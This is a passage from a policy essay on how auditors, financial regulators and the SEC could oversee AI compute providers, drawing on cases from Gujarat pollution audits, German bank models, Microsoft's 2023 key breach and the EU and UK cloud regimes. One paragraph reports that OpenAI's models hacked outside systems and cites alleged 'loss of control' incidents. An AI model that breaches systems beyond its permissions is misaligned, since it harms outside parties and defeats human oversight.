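The best evidence on who should pick the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required certain polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator in 473 plants.

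They left 240 plants under the old system. For the other 233, they changed four things:

1. The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Other technicians went back to a random sample of the plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, reported readings bunched suspiciously just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), whereas repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The effect held when the economists compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so it wasn't simply due to the new system attracting more honest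 people. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment doesn't show how much good each did. Random assignment alone might achieve little if nobody repeats the measurements, because an auditor who never sees the same client twice still has a reason to make up numbers to save time.

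The package would suit compute accounting quite well, because a second technician can recount the chips in a building or clamp another meter to the same cable, and compare the figures. It suits evaluations of model behaviour less well. According to researchers quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it is hard to know whether you can learn much from a test result about a model outside the test setting. If two competent evaluators disagree about a model's alignment, that doesn't show that either was lenient. A regulator would also struggle to assign evaluators at random when only a dozen or so organisations can do the work, some of them with ties to the company being evaluated.

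### Banks that model their own risks

International capital rules allow a more sophisticated kind of self-evaluation, in which large banks use their own models to estimate how likely their loans are to go bad. Germany introduced these models in 2007 under the Basel II rules. A bank must hold more capital against loans that are more likely to go bad, so a bank whose model produced a lower estimate could hold less capital, which is cheaper.

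German banks moved to model-based capital rules one portfolio at a time, as they got approval, so for a while similar loans came under different rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared these loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), using a national credit register. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the model-based rules defaulted more often than loans under the older, standard rules, yet banks held less capital against them.

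Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans made under the model-based rules, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than they told the regulator. Supervisors had examined and approved the models, so technical skill is not enough if an overseer looks only at the model.

Compute providers also keep figures for their own business purposes. A provider that reports 30 per cent utilisation to an overseer may have told its customer or its own capacity planners that the cluster would reach 50 per cent. Its electricity bill is based on actual consumption. An overseer could ask for these records and compare them with the official report, much as the economists compared interest rates with risk estimates. The comparison would be less reliable for chips than for loans, because a loan's outcome eventually becomes known, while nobody may ever learn how much computation a secret training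 run used.

### Microsoft's missing key

One government review has directly examined a large compute provider. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to Beijing. They forged login credentials with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts under the Department of Homeland Security, investigated and published its report in April 2024.

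The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". In 2021 Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused a large outage, and it had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intruders, because it had paid for extra logs and written its own rule for spotting unusual access to mailboxes.

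In September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post explaining how the hackers had probably obtained the key, from a file that a system saved when it crashed. It later concluded that it had no evidence for this and told the board so in November. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would. Without an outside body asking, the post might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

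The accord's four layers would hardly have helped, because the failure was in key management, not in a model. Microsoft's cloud already had the usual outside security certifications, so ordinary audits hadn't prevented the failure. The case shows that a very well-resourced provider can misunderstand its own systems and be slow to say so, but a single case can't show how often providers' self-reports are wrong, especially since the board chose it because it had gone badly.

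Microsoft accepted the findings. It expanded a programme called the Secure Future Initiative, tied part of senior executives' pay to security, moved signing keys into better-protected hardware and gave customers access to more logs at no extra charge. By its own assessment in April 2025, five of the programme's 28 objectives were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress. Three months later, hackers broke into organisations that ran Microsoft's SharePoint software on their own servers, using flaws that an earlier Microsoft patch had not fully fixed. The attack wasn't a failure of Microsoft's cloud, so it is only weak evidence about whether the keys are safer now. The board can't check, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

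### The case for letting companies check themselves

Speed is a good argument for self-evaluation. Software inside the company can stop a training run within seconds, while an outside auditor might read about the problem weeks later. The company also knows its own systems best, and its engineers can tell which alarms are unusual. An overseer that refused to use the company's measurements would lose the best data available.

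Outside audits also carry a security risk, because every outsider with access to model weights or a list of unfixed security holes is another target for thieves. Outsiders can cause accidents as well. ITPro has reported that a testing firm, Irregular, was the source of misconfigurations that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Making audits compulsory may also change how companies behave towards auditors. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to get deeper changes.

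Inside knowledge alone isn't enough, though, because people who know about a problem may not act on it. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

All this supports letting the company take the measurements, but it gives little support for letting the company choose who repeats them. In Gujarat, a small random sample of repeat visits was enough to make the threat of a check credible. An overseer of compute providers could do something similar: let the provider run the meters and send the overseer's own technician to a few sites. This would also limit how many outsiders see anything sensitive.

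### What the states have done

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for "independent verification organizations", the bodies that would employ AI evaluators. AB 1405 creates a public registry of evaluators. The laws begin to settle Desai's question about who qualifies, at least in California. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to make developers of the most powerful systems accept evaluators inside the company, and whether to define an adequate audit.

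Neither law covers compute providers as such. Both concern the people who assess AI systems, and a cloud company that only rents out chips has no system of its own to assess. Google could deal with these evaluators as the developer of Gemini, but not as an operator of data centres. A registry also does not change who pays evaluators, so a registered evaluator can still depend on the company it evaluates for next year's contract, unless the state adds something like the common pool.

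In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. Operators of large enough computing clusters would have had to run a know-your-customer check on any customer who wanted enough computing power to train one of those models, and be able to shut the job down. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. The two laws he signed in 2026 address auditors but place no duties on cluster operators.

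## How a systemic-risk regulator would oversee a compute provider

Unlike California, the UK and the EU oversee some operators of computing clusters through their financial regulators. On 13 July 2026 the UK put Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle under the direct oversight of the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave towards customers and markets. The EU had published a longer list of companies under its own regime eight months earlier. Both regimes exist because banks run much of their business on these companies' machines.

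They are also the closest thing yet to a systemic-risk regulator supervising a compute provider. They broadly follow the cycle that bank supervisors use: choose the firms that matter most, collect information, send examiners, test how the firms would cope with a disaster, report the findings privately and, if a firm does nothing, put pressure on it.

### Choosing the firms

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The three European Supervisory Authorities, one each for banking, insurance and securities markets, combine the registers and look for suppliers whose failure would do the most damage. Their *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) lists 11 criteria for this, six of them quantitative. The criteria cover the damage a large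 outage would do, the importance of the financial firms that rely on the supplier, whether they rely on it for critical work, and how easily they could replace it. A supplier has six weeks to respond before the authorities decide.

The first list, announced in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), has 19 providers. It includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but not Nvidia, CoreWeave or Meta.

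Each supplier then gets a "lead overseer", the authority whose financial firms hold the most assets among the supplier's customers. Banks have very large balance sheets, so the banking authority became lead overseer of all 19 suppliers, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). The securities authority was equally eligible. The EU's formula does not account for which authority understands data centres best, but the choice matters less in practice because the three authorities pool their staff.

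In the UK, the Treasury decides which providers to designate as critical third parties, generally on the regulators' recommendation. It considers whether a disruption could threaten the financial system's stability or confidence in it. The first four designations are part of a rolling programme, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026), so more should follow.

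Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a US bank contracts out certain work, its regulator may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation choose the most important suppliers and examine them together, but they do not publish a list of them.

### Scoring a compute provider

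A regulator that cared about AI training would need different criteria. Bank supervisors have a well-tested way of combining several criteria into one score. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, scores the world's largest banks in five categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity, and business across borders. The basic calculation is:

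**Score = average, over the categories, of (the firm's amount ÷ the total for all large firms)**

Some categories combine several indicators, and the Committee caps the score for one category. A bank that scores 1.3 per cent or more counts as globally systemically important and must hold extra capital, which rises with its score.

This version for compute providers is invented, including all the figures. Cloud A is a large general cloud, and Cloud B rents out AI chips almost exclusively.

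| Category | Total for all large providers | Cloud A | Cloud B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | 10 million | 2 million (20%) | 500,000 (5%) |
| Debt and long leases | $400 billion | $40 billion (10%) | $60 billion (15%) |
| Chip-hours spent on frontier training in a year | 10 billion | 500 million (5%) | 2 billion (20%) |
| Critical services supplied to financial firms | 2,000 | 700 (35%) | 0 (0%) |
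| **Score** | | **17.5%** | **10%** |

If the threshold is 8 per cent, both clouds are over it. But if the regulator drops the row for frontier training, Cloud A's score rises to 21.7 per cent and Cloud B's falls to 6.7 per cent. Cloud B is then below the threshold, even though it does four times as much frontier training as Cloud A. If the regulator keeps only the last row, which is roughly what the EU and the UK do, Cloud B scores zero.

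Averaging can also hide a very high share in one row. A company that hosted 30 per cent of all frontier training and had nothing in the other rows would score 7.5 per cent and stay just under the threshold. The Basel Committee lets supervisors add a bank to the list on their own judgement, and a compute regulator would need the same power. It would have to watch for companies that artificially lower their scores. Some banks shrink some activities at the end of the year, when supervisors measure them, and a cloud company could move chips or leases into a separate company.

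The scores measure only relative importance. If every provider doubled its frontier training, all the scores would stay the same, so a regulator would need another way to notice that the whole industry had become more dangerous.

### Collecting information and sending examiners

DORA's overseers can ask for information through a "simple request", which carries no penalty for a late answer, or through a formal decision, which carries penalties for late or incomplete answers. They also collect routine reports, such as organisation charts, technology budgets, security tests and audited accounts. They could in principle collect chip counts, power readings and utilisation figures in the same way, if the law gave them a reason to.

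A "joint examination team" of staff from the European authorities and national supervisors examines each supplier more closely. It can open a general investigation into one area of risk, such as how the supplier manages changes to its software, or carry out a more intrusive inspection, on site if necessary. The suppliers pay for this work through fees but, unlike the companies in the White House accord, do not choose who examines them.

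The European authorities planned to start with only about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, which is fewer than two per supplier before national supervisors lend their staff. The supervisors also have a lot to learn. At a March 2026 seminar summarised in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a speaker from one of the designated cloud companies said that a priority for the year was helping supervisors understand the technology and controls of very large clouds. This is sensible because the companies know those systems best, but an examiner who learns how a data centre works from its owner will probably also pick up the owner's view of which risks matter.

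American bank examiners have had trouble getting information from cloud providers. In April 2019 a team from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia. According to the Wall Street Journal, Amazon let the examiners read some documents on its own laptops but did not let them take anything away. The Federal Reserve had the legal right to examine Amazon's work for banks, but it lacked the long relationship and heavy sanctions that make banks cooperate with examiners.

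### Testing for a bad day

In a bank stress test, the supervisor invents a recession and calculates whether each bank would survive it. A regulator could run a similar test on a specialised AI cloud company. In a made-up example, the company has annual revenue of $12 billion, spends $5 billion on power, rent and staff, and owes its lenders $6 billion in interest and repayments, which leaves $1 billion. In the test, a customer that brings in 40 per cent of revenue goes bankrupt. Revenue falls to $7.2 billion, but running costs fall only to $4.5 billion because the company must still pay for rent and guards, leaving $2.7 billion to cover the $6 billion owed to lenders.

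The supervisor would then ask whether the cloud provider could sell its chips. The chips probably wouldn't sell for much if other providers had lost customers for the same reason and were selling theirs too.

The UK regime tests cloud providers' operations. Its regulators can require scenario tests, staged incident reports and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. A typical scenario might be the loss of a whole region's data centres on a day when many salaries are due.

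A test for AI training could borrow the method. The regulator might ask a provider to stop one customer's job on 50,000 chips without disrupting other customers, and time it. Or it might hire ethical hackers to try to copy a dummy model from the provider's machines. DORA already requires some banks to let such hackers attack their live systems every three years, and one official at the Eurofi seminar suggested that other critical sectors could benefit from the practice. Cloud companies that store frontier models would be good candidates for it.

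### Private findings, orders and penalties

After an examination, a bank supervisor usually sends the bank a private letter that lists what is wrong and sets a deadline for fixing it. If the bank doesn't act, the supervisor can issue a formal order, restrict the bank's business or fine it. The regimes for cloud companies start in the same way but give the supervisor weaker powers if the company doesn't act.

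| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers covered | 19 | 4 | Suppliers to banks, as chosen by the agencies |
| Main output | Non-binding recommendations | Binding rules and reviews of compliance | Examination reports, which client banks can also see |
| Last resort | National supervisors make banks suspend the service | Limits or a ban on serving UK financial firms | Orders, or pressure on client banks |

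Under DORA (European Union, 2022), a supplier that receives a recommendation has 60 days to agree to it or explain why not. The overseers can publicly name a supplier that refuses without a good reason. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months. For a company with $365 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $10 million a day, or about $1.8 billion in total. But these penalties are for withholding information, obstructing an inspection or failing to report on follow-up, so a company that cooperates fully can ignore the recommendation without being fined.

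The UK regime binds the four companies directly. They must follow six fundamental rules, set out in Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*, and submit a self-assessment every year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. This regime also begins with the company checking itself, but unlike under the White House accord, a public authority receives the result and can send someone to test it.

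The final sanctions share a flaw. Making banks leave a cloud would cause much of the disruption regulators want to prevent, and the cloud companies know it. The threat is credible against a small supplier or a single service, but not very credible against Microsoft as a whole.

### Whether any of this reaches AI training

Mostly it doesn't. DORA covers a supplier's technology services to regulated financial firms, and the European Supervisory Authorities explicitly exclude problems with services to other customers. The UK regulators likewise oversee only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, according to FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The US act covers work done for banks. If Anthropic trains a model on AWS's machines, none of these examiners has a reason to ask about the training run, unless it puts a bank's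 services at risk. (The EU AI Office oversees the models themselves.)

DORA's process involves AI developers mainly as third parties that oversight of their suppliers might affect. Before an examination, a supplier may explain how the overseers' plans would affect customers that are not financial firms and suggest ways to limit the harm. A cloud company could use this to protect a training run from an inspection that might interrupt it.

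Some supervision would also help AI developers as a side effect, because a cloud company often uses the same login systems, networks and staff checks for many customers. If examiners had made Microsoft replace the old signing key that let hackers into officials' email in 2023, all its customers would have been safer, not just banks. Banks also increasingly use frontier models through the cloud, so a financial regulator may ask whether the model will stay available and what the bank would do without it, but would have much less reason to ask how the developer trained the model.

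Geography further limits what these regulators can oversee. The UK designated specific companies, including Amazon's Luxembourg company and Microsoft's Irish one, but much frontier training happens in American data centres owned by other parts of the same groups. The EU can designate a whole group, but only to oversee the parts that serve European financial firms. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators would have over American cloud providers even for that purpose.

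None of the three regimes covers a specialised AI cloud with no financial customers, or a data centre that Meta uses only for itself. Lawmakers would therefore have to change the purpose of systemic-risk supervision, not just add names to the present lists, before regulators could use it to supervise AI training at compute providers.

### The outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, customers of AWS's data centres in northern Virginia lost access to many services. Two copies of an automated program were updating the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One copy was running late and applied an old set of addresses just before the other deleted that set as out of date. This left the database with no address, and the automation could not repair it. AWS engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the backlog and failures in other services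 took most of the day to clear. In Britain, customers of Lloyds and Halifax had trouble reaching their accounts.

A systemic-risk regulator would have noticed this outage immediately and asked why British banks depended on a database in Virginia, whether they had tested a way of working without it, and why AWS's automation could delete the database's only working address. AWS was not then under the UK regime, although the rules had taken effect in January 2025. The chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to the Treasury to ask why AWS was not included.

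For AI training, by contrast, the outage was a fairly small problem. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a run that stops can usually resume from the last copy, losing some hours of work. The dangerous events for a frontier model, such as thieves copying its weights or a developer training a model it promised not to train, don't stop any machines or give banks a reason to complain.

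Incident reports give a supervisor with limited staff another reason to spend most of its time on failed software updates. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, most of them caused by system failures and outside events (ESMA, *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*). Almost a third began with suppliers or other outside organisations (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*, 2026), and only 10 per cent concerned cybersecurity (Katten, *ESAs publish first report on major ICT-related incidents under DORA*).

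### Debt in the data centres

Central bankers would also notice how companies pay for data centres. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. Outside finance, mostly debt, would cover about half. The Bank warned that losses on this lending could threaten financial stability if the value of AI companies fell sharply. The following month, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, put loans from private credit funds to AI-related companies at more than $200 billion.

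Some of this debt is hard to trace. In October 2025, Meta put a Louisiana data centre into a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 per cent of the venture, which borrowed most of the roughly $27 billion cost from bond investors. Meta rents the site and can leave after a few years, but it has promised to cover part of the loss if the buildings are worth too little when it leaves. A central banker would want to know who holds the bonds, how much those investors have borrowed, and how many similar deals depend on the same few tenants.

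But a central bank can learn much of this from the lenders. It already supervises banks, and it can ask them to report their loans to data-centre companies without having any power over those companies. Debt is therefore a good reason for central banks to monitor compute providers, but a weaker reason to put central banks in charge of overseeing them.

Direct supervision would help if a provider went bankrupt, because the regulator could require a plan for orderly failure like the "living wills" that large banks must write. If a provider fails during a training run, its lenders may have a claim on the machines, so the plan would have to ensure that customers' model weights stay secret and that customers can retrieve them. Regulators usually move a failing bank's deposits to a healthier bank over a weekend, but this might be hard to copy if no other company has 100,000 chips to spare.

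### Whether closer supervision lowers risk

Supervisors pay most attention to the banks that worry them, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others can make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using differences between Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts, each with its own supervisory staff. Some districts have many large banks and others have few, so a bank that ranks fourth by size in one district might rank twentieth in another.

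Supervisors' time records showed that they spent more hours on the top-ranked banks in a district than the banks' size, complexity and risk would explain. The economists then matched banks among the five largest in their district (at most 60 at any one time) with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The two groups differed mainly in how closely supervisors watched them.

The more closely watched banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This is good evidence that supervision can reduce risk without much cost to the bank, at least for banks of this type. The matching can't rule out every other difference, since being one of the biggest banks in its area may change how a bank behaves.

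The result only partly applies to compute providers. The Federal Reserve's examiners had decades of practice, strong legal powers and many similar banks to compare. The economists could check the outcome because bad loans eventually show up in the accounts. A regulator of AI training would oversee perhaps a dozen large providers, and the worst outcomes might never have happened before. More visits would probably improve things that examiners can see and providers can fix, such as key management or the handling of customer records, but the study gives little reason to expect that examiners would also spot a dangerous model.

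Companies often argue that close supervision will slow them down. It didn't slow down the banks in this sample, which weakens that argument. But the banks in both groups already had supervisors, and a cloud company that had never had one might well find the first few years more expensive.

### Secrecy, rescues and the wrong risks

Bank supervisors keep their findings secret, and the public can't tell whether they are doing their job. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors knew nothing about them. Supervisors reply that a company will speak more frankly in private, and that publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it invites a run on a bank. For a cloud company it would invite hackers, so the case for secrecy is actually a bit stronger there. It is a case for delay, though. A regulator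 could publish most findings after the repair, and the number of overdue ones straight away. (A listed company may also have to tell investors about a serious weakness, which creates a conflict of its own.)

Designation could also look like a promise of rescue. If the government declares a company too important to fail, lenders may charge it less and scrutinise it less, which would let it borrow more. The UK regulators point out that designation differs from authorisation, the licence a bank needs, but bond investors may miss the distinction. EU suppliers can apply to be designated for a fee of €50,000, according to EIOPA's *DORA oversight*. The authorities allow this to catch suppliers they may have missed, but a supplier could also see the label as good advertising.

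Still, lenders can guess which companies matter without an official list. No US agency had designated OpenAI as systemically important when its finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI chips. The finance chief withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. If investors expect a rescue anyway, supervision with a credible plan for handling a company's failure is better than the expectation alone, but the objection holds if there is no such plan.

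People who care about AI safety should worry that the regulator would look for the wrong things. Its staff know about outages, debts and dependence on a few suppliers. They would probably examine all three very well but spend very little time on misuse of models. A law could add AI training to the regulator's mandate, and examiners can learn. Bank supervisors already check for money laundering, which harms people outside the bank and may be profitable for the bank itself. But they took decades to take it seriously, and it still competes with financial soundness for their attention. Lawmakers who wanted a central bank to oversee AI training would need to give the work a separate unit with its own budget, or the bank would tend to neglect it whenever markets were unstable.

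### Who wants this model, and what US law allows

The Treasury Committee is probably the clearest advocate. In January 2026 it urged the UK Treasury to designate major AI companies as well as cloud providers by the end of the year, to improve oversight and resilience, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, defends the regime by arguing that these suppliers "can introduce new forms of systemic risk". The cloud companies have not fought designation very hard. Google Cloud welcomed its EU designation and Amazon said it had been preparing for its own, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

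US Representatives Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council in August 2019 to consider designating the three largest cloud providers, shortly after a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Capital One customers from servers the bank rented from AWS. Phillips and Conner, in *Financial Regulatory Agencies*, a 2024 chapter for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argue more broadly that AI and the commercial clouds behind it could endanger financial stability. They want regulators to use their existing powers rather than wait for new laws. Gary Gensler, who then chaired the SEC, was also warning that AI might help cause a financial crisis.

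All of them argue for protecting the financial system, so someone who fears stolen models or AI-designed pathogens can use their methods but needs different reasons.

The Council's present powers don't fit cloud companies well. It can designate a "financial market utility", but that term is meant for organisations that run a system for moving payments or securities between financial firms, and a cloud company only rents machines to such organisations. It can also designate other financial companies, but only if at least 85 per cent of their revenue or assets comes from finance, and Amazon falls far short of that. The Council could try to stretch the first definition and defend its reading in court, but a federal judge threw out its designation of the insurer MetLife in 2016. Congress could settle the matter by creating a new category for compute providers, and it would then have to decide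 whether the category covers only their work for banks.

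## How an investor-protection regulator would oversee a compute provider

Congress would not need to create a new category of company for the Securities and Exchange Commission to oversee, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and CoreWeave are all listed in the United States and already report to it. The SEC also relies much less on its own inspectors than a bank supervisor does. Executives, auditors, shareholders and shareholders' lawyers do most of the checking, and most of them stand to lose money or their reputation if a report is false.

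### From the engineer to the courtroom

Suppose an engineer at a listed cloud company discovers that a forgotten administrator account would let a thief copy a customer's frontier model. On its way to the public, this fact would have to get through a long chain:

1. **Internal controls.** The company must have procedures that carry important facts from its staff to the people who write its reports. The engineer tells the head of security, who tells a committee of lawyers and accountants. In a badly run company, the news stops with a middle manager.
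2. **Certification.** The chief executive and the finance chief sign each annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, it isn't misleading, and that they have evaluated the controls. Knowingly signing a false certificate can be a crime.
3. **The auditor.** An outside accounting firm checks the annual accounts and, at larger companies, the controls over financial reporting. It might count the company's chips, but it has little reason to look for a forgotten administrator account unless the account opens the accounting system.
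4. **The auditor's overseer.** The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, inspects audit firms and goes back over a sample of their work. In its 2024 inspections, it found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 39 per cent of the audits it looked at, although it deliberately picks many of the riskier ones.
5. **The published report.** Companies publish a full report each year, shorter ones each quarter, and a notice called a Form 8-K within days of certain major events.
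6. **Staff review.** SEC staff go through each listed company's reports at least once every three years and send the company questions. They publish the letters after the review ends.
7. **Enforcement.** If the SEC suspects a false or missing statement, it can demand documents and testimony and seek penalties. An insider who tipped it off can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in a large case.
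8. **Private lawsuits.** Shareholders who paid too much for their shares because of a false report can sue the company for their losses.

No one oversees the external auditors in the White House accord, and no one can sue a company under the accord. The SEC's system has both safeguards, but Congress designed it for financial information. In 2024 a federal judge threw out most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian spies had hacked. He ruled that the "internal accounting controls" the law requires cover financial accounting, not cybersecurity. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. The SEC could therefore act over the administrator account only if the company misled investors about it.

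### When a safety weakness is material

The committee of lawyers and accountants must first decide whether the administrator account is material. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, from March 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins restated that a fact is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding whether to invest. For an event that may never happen, such as a theft, the Supreme Court has said since 1988 that materiality depends on how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company as a whole.

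Two hypothetical cloud companies have the same forgotten account and the same customer. The customer pays $4 billion a year and can cancel its contract if thieves copy its model. Engineers at both companies put the chance of a theft in the next year at 5 per cent.

| | Specialised AI cloud | Large general cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $400 billion |
| Share of revenue from this customer | 40% | 1% |
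| Expected loss of annual revenue (5% × $4 billion) | $200 million | $200 million |
| Expected loss as a share of revenue | 2% | 0.05% |

The weakness is almost certainly material at the specialised cloud, because a shareholder would want to know about a one-in-twenty chance of losing 40 per cent of revenue, especially if the company has large debts. The large cloud's lawyers would probably decide that it isn't material there, because the company would lose only 1 per cent of its revenue even if the theft happened.

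But the stolen model would be equally dangerous in both cases. If the thieves used it to shut down hospital computers and did $20 billion of damage, the large cloud would count only the part it expected to pay for. That might be nothing, because patients would struggle to prove that the company owed them anything.

The lawyers can't rely on percentages alone. SEC staff have warned since 1999 that a small amount can be material, for instance if it hides an unlawful transaction. The large cloud provider might have to disclose the weakness if a theft would also drive away other AI developers, or if investors own its shares mainly for the AI business. Even then, the duty to disclose would depend on how the theft would affect shareholders.

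### Nvidia and the cryptocurrency miners

In 2017 Nvidia's largest business was selling graphics cards for video games, but many people bought the cards to mine cryptocurrency, earning new coins by running calculations that verify transactions. The price of ether, a popular coin to mine, rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later.

Nvidia's managers wanted to sell to cryptocurrency miners and still have enough cards for gamers, so they launched a separate line of processors for mining. Many miners bought gaming cards anyway. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), sales staff, particularly in China, told the company that miners were behind much of the growth in gaming sales. Nvidia couldn't track which cards went to miners, but its employees' estimates also showed that mining was a significant factor.

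Nvidia left cryptocurrency mining's role in its gaming sales out of two quarterly reports. It reported in August 2017 that gaming revenue had grown by 52 per cent in a year, and in November that it had grown by 25 per cent. Both reports mentioned mining as a significant part of another business line, where Nvidia counted its special mining processors, so readers could easily conclude that gaming had grown without much help from miners. Analysts kept asking about this, because miners would stop buying if coin prices fell. Nvidia disclosed mining's role in gaming sales only in its annual report of February 2018.

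In May 2022 Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million, about five hours of revenue at its 2018 rate, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC didn't have to show that anyone meant to deceive investors, because negligence was enough for the violations it found. It also found that Nvidia lacked adequate procedures for getting this kind of information into its reports.

A shareholder lawsuit may cost Nvidia more than its $5.5 million settlement with the SEC. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 28 per cent over two days in November 2018, after demand from cryptocurrency miners collapsed and left unsold graphics cards. Investors sued, alleging that Nvidia had hidden more than $1 billion of sales to miners. In December 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Nvidia's appeal without deciding it, so the lawsuit could continue. The SEC settlement bars Nvidia from asking a court to subtract the $5.5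 million from any damages it owes those investors.

The SEC's case against Nvidia matters for AI because it concerned how customers used the chips. Nvidia's staff had heard how buyers were using its cards, and the SEC treated the staff's reports and rough estimates as information the company had, even though Nvidia could not trace individual cards.

The SEC cared about Nvidia's sales to crypto miners only because that revenue might stop. Kristina Littman, then head of the SEC's crypto and cyber unit, said Nvidia had "deprived investors of critical information" (SEC, 2022). If Nvidia's staff estimated today that a fifth of its sales in some country were going to smugglers who supplied buyers under US export restrictions, that would probably be material, because governments could cut off the revenue. But shareholders would regard a customer that paid in full for 20,000 chips as a good one,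 even if it used them to train a model to design pathogens.

### Reporting a break-in

A listed company must file a Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. It has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and the likely effect on the company. It can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the US attorney general can allow a delay to protect national security or public safety. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2023, along with a requirement that companies describe their cybersecurity management in each annual report.

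Microsoft used the new form in January 2024, after Russian hackers broke into the email of its senior leaders and security staff. It told investors that the incident had not materially affected its operations. In April the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, revealed that the hackers had also taken emails between Microsoft and federal agencies, and ordered the agencies to change any exposed passwords and keys. Microsoft's notice was useful to outsiders, but a company that judges an incident immaterial doesn't have to file one.

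The duty was still in force in September 2026, when Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, a guide for companies, listed it among the rules they had to follow. It may not last. In April, five financial trade associations, including the American Bankers Association, asked the SEC to repeal the incident rule and the annual description, or at least narrow both, according to Free Writings & Perspectives (2026). They argued that cybersecurity should not have its own disclosure rule when other risks don't.

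Congress has also addressed this problem outside securities law, in a 2022 statute that will require companies in critical industries to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. Substantial incidents include those that seriously affect safety and compromises that spread through a supplier, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The large cloud in the example above might therefore have to report a stolen model even if its shareholders wouldn't care. The White House was still reviewing the final rule on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

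### The SEC on AI disclosure

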